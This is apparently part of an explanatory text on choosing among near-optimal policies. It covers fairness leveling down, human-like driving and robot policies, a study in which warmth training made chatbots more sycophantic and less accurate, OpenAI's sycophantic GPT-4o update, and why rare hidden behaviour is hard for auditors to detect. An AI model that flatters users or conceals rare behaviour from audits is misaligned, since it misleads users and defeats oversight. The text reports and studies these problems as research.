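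Averaging makes a decision less dependent on the seed, but someone with a low average score is then rejected every time. Lotteries spread rejections across more people but make each decision less predictable. An applicant who faces one decision may prefer consistency, while one who faces many similar decisions may prefer several independent chances.

### Leveling down

A fairness method may also reduce disparity by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this leveling down. In the earlier lending example, rejecting 25 more men would be leveling down, because no additional woman would get a loan.

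Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, and each group has 1,000 people with cancer. Lowering detection in the first group to 80% would remove the disparity but miss 100 more cancers. Raising detection in the second group to 85% would find 50 more cancers but leave a disparity of 5 percentage points. A search that minimizes only disparity would select the first option.

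Leveling down can stay within an accuracy tolerance, especially when cancer is rare. If the first group contains 100,000 people, missing 100 more cancers lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to such losses because they harm some people without helping anyone, including disadvantaged groups. Their objection doesn't apply when one group can gain only if another loses, as when two people compete for one place. They accept that leveling down could sometimes be justified, but argue that developers rarely collect the evidence to justify it.

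They propose "leveling up" instead, which requires the system to reach a minimum rate for every group. In the screening example, the developer could require it to find at least 85% of cancers in each group. The system would then have to improve detection in the second group and could not let detection in the first group fall below 85%. To prevent any loss in the first group, the developer would need to set a separate minimum of 90% for it.

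Mittelstadt and colleagues note that leveling up by increasing the share of cancers found usually reduces overall accuracy, because the system raises more false alarms. A developer who allows only a small loss of accuracy might therefore be able to level down but not up.

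## Does choosing more human-like policies make them better partners?

How well self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs perform among people depends partly on what those people do and expect. Developers therefore often choose human-likeness as a secondary objective, hoping that people will find a human-like policy easier to work with.

### Why self-play can produce unfamiliar conventions

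In self-play, an agent learns by acting with copies of itself. This works very well in games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and a strong move is usually strong against any opponent. It is less reliable when players have to coordinate.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both drivers pull to their own right or both pull to their own left. Self-play can settle on either convention, and both get a perfect score on the primary metric because self-play pairs each policy only with itself. But a policy that learned to pull left will crash every time it meets a person who pulls right.

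Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that a car that meets only copies of itself may learn to drive much closer to other cars than human comfort and reaction times allow.

### KL-regularized search in games

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed an early form of the remedy in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Programs that only imitate human players tend to be weaker than the people they copy, while programs trained by self-play are strong but often play in ways people find hard to understand. They combined the two approaches by having a program look ahead, with a penalty for straying from an imitation of human play.

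For chess and Go, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. At each position s, the program next explores the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Q is the estimated value of the move, τ is the probability that the imitation model gives it, and N is the number of times the program has explored it. The second term favors moves that people often play and shrinks as the program explores them. A larger c keeps the program closer to human play and gives less weight to its value estimates.

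The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the move a person actually made, in percent. Lower ratings mean weaker players.

| Players | Imitation only | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

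Some search made the program more human-like, probably because people also plan ahead, but too much made it less human-like. The setting that best matched stronger chess players gave the search more influence. Strength and human-likeness improved together over much of the range. With some settings, the program beat the imitation model in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better.

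In Diplomacy, a board game about forming and breaking alliances, all players move at the same time, so this kind of search doesn't work. Jacob and colleagues instead gave each player a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from its policy to the human anchor. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda},$$

where u(a) is the expected reward for action a and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose people choose action B 20% of the time and action A otherwise, and B is worth 1 point more. With λ = 1, the policy chooses B about 40% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it chooses B about 93% of the time.

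The resulting program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and was much stronger against a group of earlier programs. Neither result measures how well the program works with people, but Cornelisse and colleagues cite later Diplomacy research in which similar methods improved coordination with human partners.

The Diplomacy penalty compares the distributions in the opposite order from the driving penalty, which makes it stricter about actions that people almost never take. In the earlier example of a disastrous action that people take one time in a billion and the policy takes one time in 100, the divergence is about 0.15 in the Diplomacy order and 0.01 in the driving order. Even 0.15 may be too small to prevent the disaster if the action earns enough reward.

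### Self-play driving with a human anchor

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested an anchor penalty on simulated driving in 2024. They trained on 200 traffic scenes and tested on 10,000 new ones, controlling one car while the other vehicles replayed recorded human movements. The penalty reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of cars that reached their destination from 67.4% to 76.3%. But the share that left the road rose from 7.0% to 9.3%.

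Cornelisse and colleagues then trained policies on far more simulated experience: 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They used the simple reward described earlier. The smallest useful anchor came from 30 minutes of human driving, in 200 recordings of nine seconds each.

The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic. Success means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road. A collision counts as the car's fault if the car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The last row shows a leading imitation model that doesn't use self-play.

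| Human data | Success | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The policies trained with no human data and with 30 minutes of it have nearly the same success score, but they fail in different ways. In 1,000 trips, the anchor reduces at-fault collisions from 21 to 7, but it increases trips where the car leaves the road from 6 to 14 and other collisions from 6 to 13. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of failure causes, which the success score does not measure.

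The increase in off-road driving is uncertain for any one policy, but it appears with every anchor size and in the 2024 study. Part of it may come from the recordings. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements, the simulator counted 0.8% of trips as leaving the road, and 1.2% after they rounded the movements to the actions available to the policy.

At-fault collisions also became less severe. The share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph, which makes serious injury much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The exact difference is unclear, because the average change reported for the unanchored policy (2.1 meters per second) is too low to be consistent with that 23.3%. The largest change in speed halved, from 14.8 to 7.4 meters per second.

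The anchored policy drove more slowly, taking 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average instead of 38. Arriving later lowers the discounted return, which was used for training. With the study's discount rate of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Although the two policies had nearly equal success rates, a developer who had set a 5% tolerance on discounted return would probably have rejected the anchored policy.

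### What replayed traffic can show

A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the tested car does. A test with replayed cars can therefore show whether a policy fits into the gaps that human drivers left and keeps out of their way, but not whether people would brake for it, misjudge what it was about to do or become impatient behind it.

The test's design also favors human-like policies. The recorded drivers were reacting to the person who drove the car that the policy now controls. A policy that followed that person's path at the same speed would avoid every collision, because the person did. But a safe policy that reached a junction two seconds earlier might collide with a car that would have slowed down in real traffic.

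A slow policy has the opposite problem, because replayed cars can run into it from behind. This may explain some of the increase in collisions that did not count as the anchored car's fault. Real drivers would often brake in time, but the test doesn't record the burden this would put on them.

Testing in replayed traffic can be misleading because policies can learn to handle the recordings better than they handle other drivers. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic had at-fault collision rates of only 0.2 to 0.3% in replayed traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves.

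Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies with simple rule-based cars that keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. On the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions with these cars from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the success rate stayed at 89%. With replayed traffic in the same scenes, at-fault collisions fell from 4.9% to 2.6%. The benefit was smaller when the other cars could react. It was also less consistent, since an anchor based on three hours of driving reduced the rate with the reactive cars only to 3.6%.

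These results are good evidence that an anchor helps a policy fit into recorded human traffic. They are weaker evidence that it helps with drivers who react. The rule-based cars do not behave much like human drivers, and no one in the study drove alongside the policies.

### Limiting a robot to human movements

Instead of penalizing unusual behavior, a developer can restrict an agent to movements that people have made. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, did this for a simulated robot hand that opens doors, hammers nails, turns a pen and moves a ball. Their method, MAQ, works as follows:

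1. Cut recordings of people doing the task into short sequences of actions, typically nine steps long.
2. Train a neural network to compress these sequences into a small set of codes.
3. Train the agent to choose a code, which the network turns into a sequence suited to the hand's current position.

The agent still learns from reward, but it can use only movements that the network builds from the codes.

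Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) added a second, finer set of codes in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*. The table compares both methods with RLPD, the strong learning algorithm they started from. A similarity of 1 means the agent's movements are as close to human recordings as those recordings are to one another, and 0 means they are no closer than random movements. The last column shows how often raters who saw one video of each mistook the agent for the human, so 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

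| Agent | Similarity | Task success | Mistaken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD alone | 0.11 | 68% | 25% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 52% | 37% |
| RLPD with two-level codes | 0.62 | 61% | 43% |

Both methods made RLPD more human-like but less successful. The two-level version recovered more than half of the lost success. With two weaker learning algorithms, the codes raised both average success and similarity to humans, so restricting an agent to human movements can also help it learn.

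The ratings are less certain than the similarity scores. Luqman and colleagues had 22 raters each judge 24 pairs of videos, which is only about 50 judgments per agent if the pairs were spread evenly. Chance could easily explain the difference between 37% and 43%. The researchers also ranked each agent's 25 attempts by success and human-likeness and chose clips from the top five, so the ratings describe how the agents look near their best.

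Similarity to human behavior is a poor indicator of whether an agent completes its task. On the hammering task, one of Guo and colleagues' agents scored 0.92 for similarity between its action sequences and human recordings, but it never drove in the nail. With the two-level codes, the same learning algorithm succeeded 87% of the time, while its similarity score rose only to 0.94.

An unrestricted agent can also succeed in a way that people would not want from a partner. RLPD opened the door in 96% of attempts, but Guo and colleagues describe it pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. One rater thought it opened the door "rudely". The success rate does not reflect this difference or show whether a person standing nearby would be at risk.

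### When raters like a failure

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human figure partly to match about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. The model could attempt new tasks without further training. They compared it with agents each trained from scratch on a single task.

Fifty raters watched paired videos of 45 tasks such as jumping or raising an arm. They judged the new model more human-like in 83% of cases and the other model more human-like in 4%. The new model's reward was on average 61% of the other's, but the raters thought the two succeeded about equally often. For these tasks, the reward was apparently a poor guide to what people thought the instructions meant.

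The raters sometimes found the new model human-like even when they judged that it had failed the task. A developer who selects only for human-likeness may therefore choose a policy that fails in a human-like way. The comparison does not show how much human-likeness itself reduced reward, because the rival also had the advantage of being trained separately for each task.

### Which humans, and in what respect?

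Each of these measures captures a different part of human behavior:

| Measure | What it captures | Humans it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Move prediction | Whether the program's first choice matches a person's | Online chess players of a given rating, or Go professionals |
| Driving realism | Whether features such as speed and distance from other vehicles are distributed as in recordings | Road users in recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company |
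| Movement similarity | Whether an agent's positions and actions resemble those in recordings | People controlling a simulated hand remotely |
| Ratings | Whether a short video looks human | Whatever the raters think of as normal |

High scores on these measures don't guarantee that an agent will be a good partner. In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, the imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the policy with a 30-minute anchor. But it also had more than twice as many at-fault collisions.

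It also matters whose behavior the anchor copies. The driving anchor copied only the person driving Waymo's own car, whom Cornelisse and colleagues describe as an expert driver. They left out surrounding drivers because those recordings were noisier and the drivers' skill was unknown. This may make the policy safer than an average driver, but "human-like" then refers to a small and unusual group.

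Recordings can also contain movements caused by the equipment. The people who demonstrated the hand tasks controlled the hand remotely, which made some movements jerky. One rater mistook a real person for a machine because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. An agent that copied this movement perfectly would be more similar to the recordings but might look less human.

A direct test would have people work with the agent, then measure the joint result, any harm to those people, and how well they could predict the agent's actions.

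### Meeting people's expectations

Explicable planning aims directly for predictability by making an agent act as observers expect. The planner has one model of the task as the agent understands it and another of what observers believe about the agent and its surroundings. It uses the second model to predict what observers expect the agent to do, then searches for a plan that is close to that prediction and still good enough under the first model.

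This can make a robot easier to work beside, but observers may be wrong. Suppose people expect a delivery robot to go straight down a corridor because they haven't noticed a spill that its sensors have detected. In this invented example, going straight gives a 5% chance of slipping into someone, which the robot's model values at −400, so the expected loss is 20 points:

| Route | Return in the robot's model | Match with expectations |
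|---|---|---|
| Straight down the corridor | 80 | 1.0 |
| Along the corridor's dry edge | 97 | 0.7 |
| Another corridor | 99 | 0.2 |

A planner that optimizes only for matching human expectations sends the robot through the spill. If the planner must also achieve a return of at least 95, it chooses the dry edge, which is still fairly predictable.

In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023) address this problem with a method that lets the developer set a safety bound, then searches within it for the policies that best match expectations. They developed an exact search and a faster one that finds a single suitable policy. They tested the approach in simulations and on physical robots.

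This kind of bound depends on the accuracy of the robot's model. If the model valued a slip at −80 instead of −400, going straight would have a return of 96 and meet the minimum of 95, with the same 5% chance of hurting someone. Limiting the chance of a slip directly would avoid this mistake, but neither limit helps if the robot's sensors miss the spill.

People may also read too much into predictable behavior. Methods that make an agent's goal easy to recognize from its movements can be reversed to hide the goal. When people have a mistaken expectation, it may be better to correct it. A robot that warns people about the spill can take the other corridor without surprising them, and they learn to avoid the spill themselves.

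## What went wrong when chatbots were trained to be warmer?

Companies often want their chatbots to sound warm as well as answer correctly, so warmth is a natural secondary objective. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training a model for warmth affects its accuracy. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's responses lead users to infer good intentions.

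### Making the models warmer

The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request and contained 3,667 chatbot responses. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite every response to sound like a caring close friend without changing the meaning or the facts. They compared 50 of the rewritten responses with the originals to check that the meaning and facts had stayed the same.

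They then fine-tuned GPT-4o itself and four open models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B) on the rewritten responses. They tracked warmth by using GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how much more likely a response would be after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested each model as it stood after two passes.

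### More errors, especially with sad users

The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Human graders checked a sample and mostly agreed with GPT-4o's grades.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points after adjusting for model and test.

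The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the remark expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when it expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe the warm models as about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm a false belief.

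Many of these errors would have happened even if the user had stated no belief. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), estimates a gap of 7.6 points when the user states no belief and 11.0 when the user states a false one. The false belief widened the gap by about 3.4 points.

The earlier version also gives results for each model. The table shows how many points warmth training added to the error rate, averaged over the four tests.

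| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The largest effect was on Qwen-32B, whose accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3% when a sad user stated a false belief. But the effect of sadness was less consistent across models than the average suggests. When the user didn't state a false belief, sadness widened the gap for three models and narrowed it for the other two.

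The rise of 10 to 30 points in error rates given in the paper's abstract describes the worse cases. Error rates rose by 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B.

### Nearly equal on standard benchmarks

Warmth training barely changed the same models' scores on three standard benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and AdvBench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The table gives the scores in percent before and after training.

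| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 63.8 → 55.2 | 77.1 → 75.2 | 97.9 → 98.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5 → 70.5 | 84.9 → 82.2 | 51.5 → 52.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.7 → 82.9 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 99.0 → 98.7 |
| Llama-70B | 83.4 → 83.3 | 89.3 → 88.9 | 95.4 → 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 → 82.2 | 85.9 → 86.7 | 98.7 → 98.5 |

If a developer had required each warm model to score within 3 points of the original on every benchmark, all except Llama-8B would have passed. With a tolerance of 1 point, only Qwen-32B would have passed, and it had the largest rise in errors.

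A broader primary metric would have revealed part of the problem. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA are also widely used benchmarks, and the average losses on them were well above 3 points. But testing only with plain questions would still not have revealed Llama-8B's decline, because it lost almost nothing on plain questions but lost 13 points when the user was sad.

Unlike a search inside the near-optimal set, the study's training enforced no tolerance. The researchers trained one warm version of each model and measured it afterwards, rather than training many and looking for an accurate one. Their results therefore don't show whether an accurate warm version exists or how much the losses vary between random seeds.

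Warmth is also only one part of human-likeness. Here, warmth meant GPT-4o's imitation of a close friend, and real friends sometimes disagree bluntly. A model anchored to records of real conversations might copy that bluntness too, so the results don't transfer directly to the anchor penalties that developers use for driving and games.

### Warmth or fine-tuning in general?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

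The cold responses were also a check on the rewriting. According to the earlier version, the researchers produced them by removing the warmth from the warm responses. If GPT-4o had added factual mistakes while making the responses warmer, many of them would probably have reached the cold models too.

Response length explains little of the rise in errors. Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for this only reduced the average rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

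The researchers also tried prompting the original models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them. The effects were smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32B lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions and lost the most, between 3 and 4 points, when a mistaken user was also sad or angry.

The cold models show that fine-tuning on these conversations does not necessarily reduce accuracy. However, the cold responses were also rewritten, and their concise, direct style may help a model answer factual questions. A cleaner comparison would fine-tune a model on the original responses.

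Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original responses and once with warm ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, calculated from their results.

| Test | Original responses (points) | Warm responses (points) |
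|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original responses did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which are long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions.

This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for losses on plain questions, but it doesn't apply to the largest effects in the original study. The comparison included no sad users and no false answers to factual questions. Its test of sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, covered matters of opinion. The models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time before training, so they had little room to get worse.

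Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations and used a higher learning rate, so general damage from fine-tuning may have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. Llama-8B, the only model both studies used, was also the one that lost almost no accuracy on plain questions in the original experiment.

Both findings could be right if a lot of training on mismatched conversations harms accuracy in any style, while a small amount harms it mainly when the responses are warm. To find out, someone would have to give the original experiment a control with unrewritten responses and test that control with sad and mistaken users.

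### Attempts to keep warmth without the loss

One approach is to match the training data to the tasks. Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as their tests and gave every response a warm tone. After training on these examples, all three models stayed within 3 points of their original accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

The models trained on task-matched data got worse in other ways. Their scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 9 to 23 points. They also gained less warmth. On a five-point scale of empathy in counseling, the larger conversation dataset had raised two of the three models by 0.8 and 0.9 points, while the task-matched data raised the same two by only about 0.1. Some of the accuracy may have survived because the models changed less.

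In another version, the tone was direct for math, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This made all three models somewhat less sycophantic, but they still sided with the user at least 90% of the time. A single run of reinforcement learning with a reward centered on empathy gave a similar trade-off. Empathy rose by 0.3 points on the same scale, while factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 percentage points.

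In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote users' messages in the training data to be skeptical and blunt, and changed the responses to be warm and calm the situation without giving in. The idea is that a model trained only on pleasant exchanges may learn warmth and compliance together.

On two of their four models, ordinary warmth training increased compliance with harmful requests, unlike in the AdvBench results above. Training on the new data reduced compliance below the original level on all four and still made the models warmer. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, the models became safer but no warmer, so the calming responses were needed to add warmth. The researchers measured safety but not agreement with false claims, and MMLU scores fell slightly, so they have not yet shown that the method protects accuracy.

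A third approach leaves the training unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activity while it generates text. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found directions in that activity that correspond to warmth and sycophancy. The two directions are similar, so changing one trait tends to change the other. The researchers developed a way to separate them and tested it on Llama 2, a model from 2023, with scores from 0 to 100.

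| Adjustment | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, directions separated | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Separating the directions recovered some warmth, but the model remained much colder than before. Adding warmth alone did not increase sycophancy, though sycophancy was already so high that the test might have missed a rise.

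Newer models have the same difficulty. In *FIGS* (2026), eight models from that year, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Prompting them to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings when they should have. About half of the new failures were severe.

However, the link between friendliness and sycophancy varies. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), in 9 of 13 cases, models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, but playing a character at all often made a model less sycophantic than usual.

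### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT, a deployed chatbot, had a related problem a year before the warmth study appeared in its final form. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

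Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable responses, so the new signal based on them probably made the problem worse.

Before release, OpenAI checked the model in several ways:

- **Offline evaluations**, which cover areas such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
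- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users tried the new model, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers** did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh good scores and satisfied users. It released the update, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

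The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault because they counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just started to reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people could be expected to get good ratings.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

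OpenAI then changed its release process. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, and committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish each update's known limitations. The sycophancy tests check for a known fault, while hands-on testing is more likely to catch one that nobody has thought to measure.

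### Comparing the two cases

In one respect, the GPT-4o episode is closer than the warmth study to choosing within a near-optimal set. OpenAI had a candidate that passed its usual evaluations, and it relied partly on users' approval to decide whether to release it. The harm was sycophancy, which was unmeasured and probably correlated with approval.

The warmth study is much better evidence about cause than OpenAI's account, because the researchers controlled the training data and could compare warm models with cold ones. OpenAI made several changes at once and then withdrew them together, so the recovery doesn't show which change caused the problem. Its account doesn't include results for the same update without the new feedback signal.

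Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off they found already affects deployed systems. But OpenAI's new thumbs-up signal rewarded approval, and users may approve of a response that agrees with them even if its tone is cool. The warmth study did not reward approval and only trained models to imitate friendly text. The two cases may therefore have different causes, and correcting one would not necessarily correct the other. For example, removing the thumbs-up signal would not correct a model that had learned to agree with people from its training examples.

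## How hard is it to find harmful behavior inside the set?

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. Even an auditor who knows what to look for may miss a behavior that an agent shows only in a few rare situations. Shihab and colleagues calculated how many situations an auditor would have to check. The number depends on both the size of the near-optimal set and how much each check reveals, and some huge sets are easy to audit.

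### What an audit has to find

The calculation uses total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For distributions p and q over a list of outcomes, this equals half the sum of the differences:

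$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

If human drivers brake with probability 0.9 in some situation and a policy brakes with probability 0.5, the distance is 0.4. This distance is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1, unlike KL divergence.

The distance between two policies' occupancy measures is the share of discounted time that would have to move to turn one into the other. Shihab and colleagues treat two occupancy measures as equivalent if they are within 1/H of each other, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, H is 100, so the limit is 1% of discounted time.

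Occupancy capacity measures how many different kinds of behavior the near-optimal set contains at this resolution. Let N be the smallest number of footprints needed for every policy in the set to be within 1/H of at least one of them. The capacity is log₂ N, so a capacity of 10 means 1,024 kinds of behavior. (Hsu and Calmon's capacity for classifiers instead measures disagreement about a single input.)

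This resolution is too coarse to detect very brief behavior. The first step of a run accounts for exactly 1/H of the discounted time, so two policies that differ only in their first action count as equivalent, even if one of those actions is disastrous.

The auditor has a list of policies the developer might have deployed, but doesn't know which one is in use. In each audit query, the auditor picks a state and learns how likely the deployed policy is to take each action there. The audit succeeds if, with probability at least 2/3, the auditor estimates the policy's footprint to within 1/H.

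A query reveals little when almost all the policies give the same answer. Shihab and colleagues say policies have b-sparse signatures if, in every state, at most b of them deviate from that state's usual answer.

### Why sparse signatures make auditing slow

Suppose the developer picks one of M policies at random, and their footprints are so far apart that the auditor has to name exactly the right one. With b-sparse signatures, n queries are enough to do this with probability at most (nb + 1)/M. The proof has four steps:

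1. Write down the n queries that the auditor would make if every answer were the usual one. The auditor's strategy fixes this list in advance.
2. Each query on the list gets an unusual answer from at most b policies, so the whole list can expose at most nb policies. Let k be the number it exposes.
3. The deployed policy is one of these k with probability k/M. Assume that the auditor then always identifies it.
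4. Otherwise, every answer is the usual one, and the M − k remaining policies fit the answers equally well. The auditor has to guess, and is right with probability 1/(M − k).

The chance of success is therefore at most

$$\frac{k}{M}+\frac{M-k}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{M-k}=\frac{k+1}{M}\le\frac{nb+1}{M}.$$

Choosing queries at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies, and the limit applies to each of them.

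### 1,024 policies and 921 queries

This limit has a large effect in Shihab and colleagues' hidden-branch environment, where every policy is optimal. Every run begins in the same state, and the agent then enters one of 1,024 branches at random. For each branch, one policy takes an unusual action all along that branch and the ordinary action everywhere else.

A query on any branch gets an unusual answer from only one policy, so b is 1. To succeed 90% of the time, the auditor needs (n + 1)/1,024 to be at least 0.9, which takes 921 queries. The number grows in proportion to the number of policies:

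| Policies | Capacity | Queries for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 14 |
| 128 | 7 | 115 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 921 |

Each extra unit of capacity doubles the number of policies and roughly doubles the number of queries. A stricter tolerance would not reduce the work, because all the policies tie for the best return.

An auditor who could only watch ordinary runs would need even longer. The unusual action appears in one run out of 1,024 on average, so the auditor would need about 2,360 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it. Srivastava gives the general rule that if a share p of random tests triggers the behavior, the chance of missing it in m tests is (1 − p)ᵐ. If the trigger appears in one test out of 1,000, an auditor needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of detecting it.

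The figure of 921 is based on treating every branch as equally suspicious. If the auditor had good reason to put 90% of the probability on 50 particular branches, checking those 50 would be enough.

### 3,432 routes and 14 queries

Shihab and colleagues also give an example of a larger set that is easy to audit. An agent crosses an 8×8 grid from one corner to the opposite corner and receives a reward only on arrival. The shortest routes consist of seven moves right and seven moves down in any order, so 3,432 routes have the same return.

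The auditor can find the agent's route by asking which move it makes in the first square, then asking the same about the square that move leads to, and so on. After 14 queries, the auditor knows the whole route. This is close to the fewest possible, because 11 answers with two options each could distinguish only 2,048 routes, and the agent has more than that to choose from.

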